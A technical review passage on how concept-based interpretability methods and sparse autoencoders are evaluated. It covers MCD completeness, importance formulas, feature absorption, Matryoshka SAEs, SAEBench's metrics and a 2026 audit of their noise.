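Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, drop the assumption that a concept is a single direction. In their method a concept is a subspace, which may be a plane or have dozens of dimensions. A clustering algorithm groups activations that are weighted sums of one another, and PCA then finds the main directions within each group. They apply this to the last layer, where the score for a class is $\phi \cdot w + b$, with $\phi$ the activation and $w$ the weights for that class. They can therefore compute completeness from the weights, without measuring accuracy:

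$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ that lies outside all the concepts.

A common test of faithfulness is to paint over the part of the image where the most important concept is active, then the part for the next most important, and measure how fast accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the classifier relies on these concepts. But in a picture of a dog, the steepest fall would come from a single concept that covers the entire dog, because painting over that region removes the dog. Such a concept tells a reader only that the dog mattered, which an ordinary heatmap of important pixels would also show.

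Something similar happened with PCA and with a version of MCD that forces concepts to be orthogonal, where accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. On a photograph of a golden retriever, PCA used 142 concepts, but only one contributed noticeably to the prediction. The unrestricted version of MCD separated the head from the fur.

Forcing concept directions to be at right angles can have this effect. For example, suppose the class weights $w$ are the sum of a "head" direction and a "fur" direction of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If a method keeps the head direction and forces all other directions to be at right angles to it, the head direction accounts for 90% of $|w|^2$, although head and fur contribute equally to $w$.

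Any of these methods can cover more of $w$ by returning more concepts, so comparing completeness alone would reward long lists. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore add concepts until completeness reaches 0.5 and compare what each method needed to get there. These are averages over ten classes of images for one network, a ResNet50 with an improved training procedure:

| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Appearance |
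|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | medium broad |
| MCD with right angles | 4.8 | 44.2 | one broad, the rest narrow |
| MCD with k-means clusters | 2.7 | 74.7 | very broad |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | one broad, the rest narrow |

The first two rows have the same completeness, the same number of concepts and the same dimensions, yet only the first gives a useful breakdown of the dog. So completeness and brevity together don't guarantee an informative explanation. Vielhaben and colleagues judged appearance by inspecting three classes themselves, without outside participants.

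They stress that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD. But MCD uses more directions in total, since its 4.8 concepts of 44 dimensions each make about 210 directions, compared with PCA's 147. Whether MCD is more concise depends on whether a person can understand a 44-dimensional concept as one thing.

The 0.5 level is a practical choice that leaves half of $|w|^2$ unexplained. It is also easier to reach on some networks than others. Five MCD concepts gave a completeness of 0.89 on the original ResNet50 but only 0.49 on the improved version.

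Vielhaben and colleagues also disagree with the idea behind Yeh and colleagues' extra term $R(c)$. They argue that pushing concepts toward readability after the network is trained may make the network look more interpretable than it is. For the sake of faithfulness, they accept concepts that non-experts could find confusing.

### PCA, k-means and NMF on five scores

Fel and colleagues scored PCA, k-means and NMF on reconstruction, sparsity and stability, and on two measures of whether the reconstructions look like activations the network might produce. FID is the distance between the distributions of real activations and reconstructions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how far each reconstruction lies from the nearest real activation. Lower is better for both, and the best values are in bold.

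| Score | Network | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | EfficientNetV2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | **0.38** |
| FID | ResNet50 | **0.17** | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| FID | MobileNetV2 | **0.24** | 0.33 | **0.24** |
| OOD | EfficientNetV2 | 2.44 | **1.76** | 1.98 |
| OOD | ResNet50 | 0.36 | **0.29** | **0.29** |
| OOD | MobileNetV2 | 0.16 | **0.15** | **0.15** |

K-means reconstructs each activation as the center of its cluster. These centers lie close to real activations, which helps the OOD score, but k-means maps thousands of different activations to a few points, which hurts FID. PCA can reconstruct negative values that a layer ending in ReLU never outputs, and this can hurt its OOD score.

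Over all fifteen combinations of the five scores and three networks, k-means is best or tied for best in nine, PCA in five and NMF in four. Fel and colleagues nevertheless chose NMF. It is never the sole worst method, and they cite earlier user studies in which people found its concepts easy to interpret. Their choice is reasonable, but the scores alone don't determine it, since counting wins would favor k-means.

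They also trained an SAE, but only to show its concepts for the class "rabbit" beside those of the other methods, and they report no scores for it.

### How the importance formula reorders concepts

Fel and colleagues also compared ways of computing a concept's importance. Their analysis is simplest at the last layer, where the class score is

$$y = uV^{\top}w + b = \sum_j u_j\,(v_j \cdot w) + b$$

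with $u_j$ the coefficient of concept $j$, $v_j$ its direction and $w$ the class weights. The gradient, on which the TCAV score relies, is $v_j \cdot w$. It doesn't depend on whether the concept is present in the image. Occlusion, the plain removal score $I_j$, comes to $u_j (v_j \cdot w)$.

Gradient and occlusion scores can easily disagree. If concept A has a coefficient of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, and concept B has a coefficient of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, A ranks first by gradient. B ranks first by occlusion, because removing B changes the output by 0.5 and removing A changes it by 0.2.

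Other formulas rank the concepts differently. CRAFT, a concept method from 2023, scales all the concepts down by random amounts and uses Sobol indices to measure how much of the output's variance comes from each one. At the last layer this measure grows with the square of $u_j(v_j \cdot w)$, so a concept that counts heavily against a class can rank as high as one that counts heavily for it. VarGrad uses the variance of the gradient, which is zero for every concept at the last layer, so it gives no ranking there.

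To choose between the formulas, Fel and colleagues used deletion, insertion (adding concepts back one at a time) and μFidelity, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in output with each group's total importance. They proved that at the last layer, occlusion and three other formulas get the best possible result on all three tests. This is because removing a concept lowers the class score by exactly $u_j(v_j \cdot w)$, and the four formulas compute that same quantity up to constants. The proof therefore supports these formulas only if importance means the effect of removal. It doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the output is no longer a weighted sum of the coefficients, and the tests gave worse results there.

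A ranking of concepts for a whole class can also hide differences between images. Among images of lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of cases, but it also led the network to label an orange as a lemon. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Better reconstruction and less stable concepts

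*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing scores for SAEs, using four large vision models. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed activations better than two variants of NMF that also work when activations are negative, but the SAEs' concepts were less stable. To measure stability, the study trained each SAE four times on the same data with different random seeds, then paired the directions of two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity. Identical dictionaries would score 1.

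For one common type of SAE on the vision model DINOv2, the average value was about 0.5. The study suggests this means that roughly half of the concepts survive a new run and half are new. It could also mean that every concept comes back partly changed. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its counterpart from another run. SAEs trained on language models have a similar problem.

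The proposed remedy requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version that allows small deviations from this rule reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs and was about as stable as the older methods, so good reconstruction doesn't have to come with instability. Stability alone is still a weak guarantee, because a method that returned the same misleading dictionary every time would get a perfect stability score.

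### What user studies found about faithfulness scores

None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this for heatmaps that mark the pixels behind a classifier's decision. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and the heatmaps, then predicted its answers on new images. The heatmaps helped in some situations, such as spotting a classifier that relied on the background, but they didn't help people understand a classifier's mistakes. Faithfulness scores were poor predictors of how much the heatmaps helped.

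In the same kind of test, CRAFT, which combines NMF concepts with Sobol indices, did better than heatmaps in two of three situations. This fits Fel and colleagues' argument that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, and people also need to know what it detects there. But the finding about faithfulness scores comes from heatmaps. The CRAFT result covers only one combination of methods, so it doesn't show whether concept sets with better deletion scores are also more useful.

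### Testing the measures themselves

By 2024 there were dozens of scores for concepts but little evidence about how well they worked. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) borrowed a procedure that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They tested whether each measure is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning that it measures what it should. They used 200 concepts from the small language model Pythia-70M, half of them single neurons and half SAE latents.

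For faithfulness, Li and colleagues change an activation $h$ along a concept's direction $v$ and record how the output changes. Ablation removes the concept with the smallest possible change:

$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

The alternative is a tiny push in the concept's direction. The researchers measured the effect on the training loss, the whole distribution of next words, the predicted word and the true next word, which gave seven usable combinations of intervention and measure.

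For readability, they collected the words that activate a concept most, along with the context words that matter most for them, and scored how similar these words are. Two of the similarity measures, UCI and UMass, come from topic modeling and count how often words occur together. UCI is the NPMI formula without its denominator. The other two compare the words' embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent them. They separately scored the words a concept makes more likely in the output. The last readability measure, the LLM-Score, resembles SAEBench's interpretability score, except that GPT-4 guesses how strongly a concept is active, not just whether it is.

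Reliability had two main tests, each with a pass mark of 0.9. One was the correlation between two runs of the same measure. The other, Cronbach's alpha, is high when the concepts that score well on one part of the data also score well on the others:

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma^2_{j}}{\sigma^2_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_j$ is the variance of the concepts' scores on part $j$ of the data and $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ the variance of their totals. Four measures failed:

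| Measure | Failed on | Likely reason according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | repeated runs | random sampling in the language model |
| Small push, effect on loss | parts of the data | gradient and loss are linked during training |
| UCI | parts of the data | word sequences vary a lot between concepts |
| UMass | parts of the data | word sequences vary a lot between concepts |

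UCI also produced some strange rankings. One SAE latent responded to "north", "west", "east" and similar words. Of the 200 concepts, an embedding measure ranked it first and the LLM-Score ranked it third, but UCI ranked it 172nd, apparently because a text often mentions only one direction. This differs from the error in topic models, where NPMI overrated obscure words that always appear together.

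Three people then rated the concepts from 1 to 5, and their rankings agreed fairly well, with a tau of 0.72 to 0.81. The best embedding measure had a tau of 0.56 with their ratings of the activating words, and the LLM-Score had 0.54. Li and colleagues rejected the LLM-Score as unreliable, but it followed human judgment almost as well as the measure they recommended. Its bigger practical drawback was its cost, about a dollar per concept.

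The LLM-Score barely correlated with human ratings of the words that a concept promotes in the output (a tau of 0.09). Readability measures for activating words and those for promoted words also correlated with each other at below 0.15. An accurate description of what activates a latent can therefore provide very little information about what the latent does.

The correlations between readability and faithfulness were also low, between 0.0 and 0.3. Li and colleagues treat this as a good sign for the measures, because measures of different qualities should not correlate. But it also means that a high score on one quality is weak evidence of the other, which is a problem for someone who wants a concept set with both. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the low correlations, because the unreliable measures had already been removed. The faithfulness measures didn't agree closely with one another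 either, with an average correlation of about 0.5, so two of them would typically disagree on a quarter of the pairs.

The measures agreed more when averaged over whole methods. SAE latents beat single neurons on every readability and faithfulness measure compared. A single TCAV concept for harmful questions, trained on labeled examples, beat the average SAE latent. Topic models showed the same difference in agreement between whole models and single topics. An SAE can be the better method on average and still contain many latents that are easy to read but have little effect on the output. Li and colleagues found the same correlations in other layers and in GPT-2, but both models are very small by current standards.

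## SAEBench: good reconstruction does not mean well-separated concepts

Researchers proposed many new SAE designs in 2024, mostly on the evidence that they reconstructed activations better than earlier designs at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether better reconstruction comes with improvements in other qualities. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and computed eight scores for each SAE. At the low L0 values that researchers usually choose, the design that separated concepts best ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction.

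### Testing SAEs on concepts known in advance

Earlier studies had evaluated SAEs on more than reconstruction. Gao and colleagues, who proposed the TopK SAE in 2024, also checked whether single latents matched labeled concepts in 61 classification datasets, though they called this score "quite noisy". Other researchers used board games, where they could list all the concepts a good SAE should find.

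*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small networks of the same type as a language model. One was trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games, all given only as lists of moves. The chess network predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and simple probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. The concepts to look for were therefore statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

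The study trained over 500 SAEs per game and gave each SAE two scores. Coverage takes each concept, finds the single latent that detects it best, and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of concepts, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is a detector that counts latent $i$ as "on" when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. The $F_1$ score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that raise an alarm). Board reconstruction uses many latents together. It keeps those that indicate some concept with a precision of at least 0.95, fills in the board from them, and computes $F_1$ for the result. These are the best values for any SAE:

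| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board | Othello: coverage | Othello: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In chess, the latents together recover most of the board (0.85), but the best single latent for an average concept detects it poorly (0.48). The SAE captures much of the information, but not with one latent per concept.

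L0 and loss recovered did not reflect some of the differences between SAEs. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on both, but those with 8,192 had better coverage and board reconstruction. In chess, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than p-anneal SAEs but about the same coverage. Still, the SAEs with the best coverage and board reconstruction were those that reconstructed activations well with few latents. So reconstruction and L0 could be used to find a group of good SAEs, but not to reliably rank the SAEs within it.

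### How sparsity produces latents with holes

A concept can be spread over several latents because the training objective rewards it. Suppose 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) name mammals, and 20 of them are "pig". The natural solution is a "mammal" latent that is active on all 100 and a "pig" latent that is active on 20. The SAE can reconstruct the tokens equally well with fewer activations if the pig latent's direction also includes the mammal direction, because the mammal latent can then stay off whenever the token is "pig".

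| | Separate latents | Pig latent absorbs "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the mammal latent | 100 | 80 |
| Tokens that activate the pig latent | 20 | 20 |
| Mean L0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Mammals that the mammal latent misses | 0 | 20 |

The second solution has a lower L0 and the same reconstruction, so training favors it, even though its mammal latent is a worse detector. If L0 is fixed, the SAE can use the spare activation for something else, which improves reconstruction instead.

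Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss when one concept implies another. Let $\delta$ be the amount of the mammal direction that the pig latent takes over, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both concepts and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one, the average sum of the two latents is

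$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In the example this is $0.2(2-\delta) + 0.8$, which falls from 1.2 to 1.0 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets the pig latent's direction grow longer as it takes in "mammal". If an SAE keeps every direction at length 1, as many do, the pig latent's activation has to reach about 1.41. The sum then falls only to 1.08, so the incentive is smaller but remains.

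Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general concept breaks up into several narrower ones. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". This can be harmless, since a reader can see both halves. Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, a latent looked like a detector for words starting with S and had an $F_1$ of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it after taking out its "starts with S" component made no significant difference.

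Such a hole would barely lower an interpretability score. Every text that activates the mammal latent is about a mammal, so "mammals" describes it well. The judge loses a point only if one of the ten random texts mentions a pig.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. In small simulations, a weaker form appeared even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

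### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective so that absorption costs something. Their SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only its first $m_1$ latents, then its first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

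Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary term that TopK SAEs also use. In the main experiments, $\mathcal{M}$ contained the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose "mammal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "pig" comes later, and that their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. On a pig token, the smallest group can use only the mammal latent. If that latent is on, the group misses the pig part and has a squared error of 1. If the pig latent has absorbed "mammal", the mammal latent is off and the error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the token perfectly either way, but the smallest group's higher error now penalizes absorption.

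This protection depends on the two latents being in different groups, because the old incentive is unchanged within a single group. Experiments with other numbers of groups fit this account. A version with three groups had more absorption than the standard five, while a version with ten had slightly less but reconstructed activations clearly worse.

### What SAEBench computes

SAEBench compares the Matryoshka design with six others:

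| Design | How it keeps the number of active latents low |
|---|---|
| ReLU | penalty on the sum of the latents' values |
| p-anneal | penalty on the sum of the values raised to a power $p$, which shrinks during training so that the sum gets closer to L0 |
| Gated | separate calculations for whether a latent is on and how large it is |
| JumpReLU | a learned threshold for each latent |
| TopK | only the $k$ largest latents for each token stay on |
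| BatchTopK | as TopK, but the limit applies to the average over a batch of tokens |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK with nested reconstructions |

Karvonen and colleagues trained versions with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, or the much smaller Pythia-160M.

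SAEBench's eight scores include loss recovered (read together with L0), the interpretability score, and a measure of unlearning through selected latents. The other five test whether the SAE gives separate concepts separate latents.

The k-sparse probing score is the accuracy of a probe trained on only the $k$ most relevant latents, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 5. The evaluation uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French, and averages each latent over a text's tokens. The score measures how well latents line up with concepts. Ordinary probes on the full activation are a much stronger baseline.

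The absorption score uses the first letters of words, as in the work of Chanin and colleagues. For each letter, the evaluation

1. trains a probe on the model's own activations and takes its direction $p$ as the true direction for "starts with this letter";
2. uses k-sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter, beginning with the best one and adding another only if it raises $F_1$ by more than 0.03, so that harmless splitting doesn't count as absorption;
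3. goes through the test words that the probe classifies correctly and looks for those where the main latents contribute less along $p$ than the original activation contains;
4. computes, for those words, the share of the contribution that comes from other latents.

With $a_i$ for the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its direction, that share is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

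If the main latents contribute 3 and others contribute 1, the word scores 0.25. A word like "short", on which the main latent is off, scores 1. All remaining words score 0. SAEBench reports one minus the average of these scores, so that higher is better.

The original version counted a case only if removing the absorbing latent changed the model's spelling, which limited it to the first 17 or so layers of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEBench version works at any layer and includes partial absorption, but it no longer checks whether the model uses the latent. Its published settings also have no minimum size for a contribution, so any other latent that points even slightly along $p$ counts. This may add some ordinary overlap between directions to the total.

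Later studies still rely on the first-letter test. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses much the same setup, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds families of related concepts. First letters are convenient because the right answer is always clear, but they are an odd stand-in for concepts like "mammal".

RAVEL measures whether one fact about an entity can change while the others stay the same. The evaluation encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, then learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris so that the model gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language. Each SAE gets a cause score for changing the intended fact and an isolation score for preserving the others, and the RAVEL score is their average. An SAE that changed nothing would fail on cause and score almost perfectly on isolation, so it should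 get about 0.5. A supervised method with many more trainable parameters reached 0.87, so the useful range of the score is fairly narrow.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. It trains on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it picks up gender along with profession. A separate probe for gender then identifies the latents to remove. Each latent gets the score

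$$I_a = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $P$ is the gender probe's weight vector and the bracket is the difference between the latent's average values for the two genders. The evaluation sets the top latents to zero, 20 of them in the main results, and tests the profession classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

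$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the gender latents are removed, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the removal closes half of the gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$, so the SAE scores 0.5. Removing gender latents that also carry information about professions would lower $A_{\text{abl}}$.

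TPP needs no biased data. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and finds the latents that matter most to each class. It then sets one class's latents to zero and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the average loss for the class whose latents were removed, minus the average loss for the other classes. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score.) If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points, the score for that class is 0.23.

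SCR and TPP set latents to zero because this is a harder test than pushing them to new values. Changing one or two strong latents can be enough to alter a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over twenty, but setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the chosen group contains nearly all of it. As one check on the scores, the 2024 study showed that they rise as an SAE trains. This is a fairly weak check, and a 2026 audit raised new doubts about both scores.

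### The best separation came with average reconstruction

For L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank the SAE variants by loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal, ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappear, but p-anneal and ReLU still score lower.

At L0 values between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAE nevertheless had the best results on five of the eight scores: absorption, k-sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. SAEBench reports a lead of 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. Above an L0 of 200, the Matryoshka SAE often had no advantage.

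Bussmann and colleagues give figures for an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who compared only the top row would choose BatchTopK. But its two-point gain comes at least partly from absorption, because its latents can fail to fire on some examples of their concept when that saves an activation. The two designs had about the same interpretability scores, so comparing those scores wouldn't have revealed the difference either.

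SAE designs differ in more than one way, so it is hard to say what causes a reversal. A variant of the Matryoshka SAE gives cleaner evidence. BatchTopK is a Matryoshka SAE with a single group, so Bussmann and colleagues could move between the two by giving the full dictionary more weight in the loss. The reweighted SAE matched BatchTopK on the language model's prediction loss but did worse than the standard Matryoshka SAE on absorption and SCR. Changing only the weighting therefore improved reconstruction but worsened separation.

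The study of Matryoshka SAEs is not fully independent of the benchmark, because the two share authors and Bussmann and colleagues chose between versions of their design partly by these same scores. This could inflate the lead a little, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 0.05 and 0.49.

The ranking of other designs also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs beat p-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but consistently did worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs were the worst on loss recovered and also on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so for them poor reconstruction did go with poor results on those four metrics. But ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best results on probing with a single latent. That score is less informative than the others, because most SAEs fall within a narrow range on it.

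### Larger dictionaries and the choice of L0

Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and the interpretability score for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Choosing the dictionary size by reconstruction and interpretability score would therefore lead to the largest one, which for most designs had the worst-separated concepts. The same pattern holds in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind with up to a million latents, where TPP also fell with size.

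Karvonen and colleagues suspect that scores fall with dictionary size because of feature splitting, since a larger dictionary has room for more specialized latents. A simpler possible explanation for SCR is that removing 20 latents takes away a smaller fraction of a large dictionary than of a small one. They therefore repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents removed, and most designs still got worse with size. ReLU improved, although its scores stayed the lowest. The largest SAEs may also have needed more training, since all sizes trained on the same amount of text.

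The best L0 depends on the score:

| Score | Where it tends to be best |
|---|---|
| Interpretability score | low L0 |
| k-sparse probing, SCR | moderate L0 |
| Loss recovered, absorption | high L0 |
| RAVEL, TPP | high L0, above 400 |

The absorption result fits the pig example, because training rewards holes in a latent less when the SAE can activate more latents at once. The split between SCR and TPP is harder to explain, since both remove a concept's latents and measure side effects. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, which would lower TPP and RAVEL scores, but it should then lower SCR scores too. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise against combining the scores into one number because any weights would be arbitrary.

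A new SAE with an L0 of 100 could therefore score higher on SCR than an old one with an L0 of 30 without being a better design. SAEBench recommends training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing their scores across that range.

### One language model carries most of the evidence

On Pythia-160M, loss recovered followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but the scores that depend on labeled concepts did not. The Matryoshka SAE lost its advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the small model may not represent spelling, professions or gender well enough for an SAE to separate them. That is plausible, and it would mean that a low score can be caused by the model instead of the SAE.

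Results from the two board-game networks support the same conclusion. Bussmann and colleagues tested their design with the coverage and board-reconstruction scores. They found no clear advantage over other designs, and a slight disadvantage in chess at high L0, though they note that an L0 of 150 is already a large share of the chess network's 512 dimensions. But these are the only tests of the design on a trained network with a full list of correct concepts, so the lack of an advantage deserves some weight.

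The main comparison therefore rests on one layer of one model with two billion parameters. One clear case is enough to show that ranking SAEs by reconstruction can give the wrong order for how well they separate concepts, but it is weaker evidence that nested dictionaries are better in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

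## The 2026 audit of SAEBench: noise and validity

Karvonen and colleagues warned that some of SAEBench's scores were noisy, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how noisy they were. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and helped build its absorption score. He recommends that researchers stop using two of the other scores, SCR and TPP, which were part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

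The audit covers k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and the interpretability score. It also covers sae-probes, a version of k-sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after the benchmark was published and uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin checked whether each score stays the same when nothing about the SAE changes, whether it improves with training and distinguishes between SAEs, and whether it tracks dictionary quality when the correct dictionary is known.

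### Scoring the same SAE five times

Most of these evaluations involve random choices, such as which latents to describe or which examples to train a probe on. Chanin ran every evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Any difference between the five results is noise. He reports this noise as the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation $s$ divided by the mean.

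| Score | Mean | $s$ | CV | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| k-sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
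| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap between them means anything. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% limit is 2.78:

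$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\, s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs must differ by about 0.083 (3.93 × 0.021) before a single run of each is enough to tell which is better. The SAE in the audit scores only 0.094, so another SAE would need about 0.177, nearly twice as much. On sae-probes, the audited SAE scores 0.800 and another would need only 0.808.

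Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier of 3.93 drops to about 2.3 with three runs per SAE and about 1.5 with five. (His text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.)

The CV is a poor guide to which scores are usable. It is very large for TPP with few latents, partly because the score is close to zero. SCR with ten latents has almost four times the CV of one-latent probing, but its smallest reliable difference is slightly smaller. Noise matters only relative to the usual gap between SAEs, which is small for probing.

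RAVEL's cause and isolation scores have CVs of 2.8% and 2.5%, but their average, the overall RAVEL score, has a CV of 0.2%. Evidently, runs that change the intended fact more often also disturb the other facts more, so the errors cancel in the average.

Chanin repeated this test on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out RAVEL for GPT-2 small and Llama. The pattern was similar, though SCR with 500 latents reached a CV of 27% on GPT-2 small.

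### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. A useful score should improve as an SAE learns, and most of the scores did.

TPP improved in all four SAEs when the evaluation removed ten latents and got worse in all four when it removed 50 or more. SCR with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For the sparser one, the fitted line drops by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens it covers. That drop is about half of the Gemma Scope SAE's score of 0.174.

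SCR and TPP scores seem to rise early in training and decline later. Chanin fitted the lines only to the period after the first 100 million tokens, and in a separate check, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics with ten latents. His data therefore don't support his reading that the declines imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which would be absurd. The early rise may be why the 2024 study that introduced the metrics found that scores rise with training.

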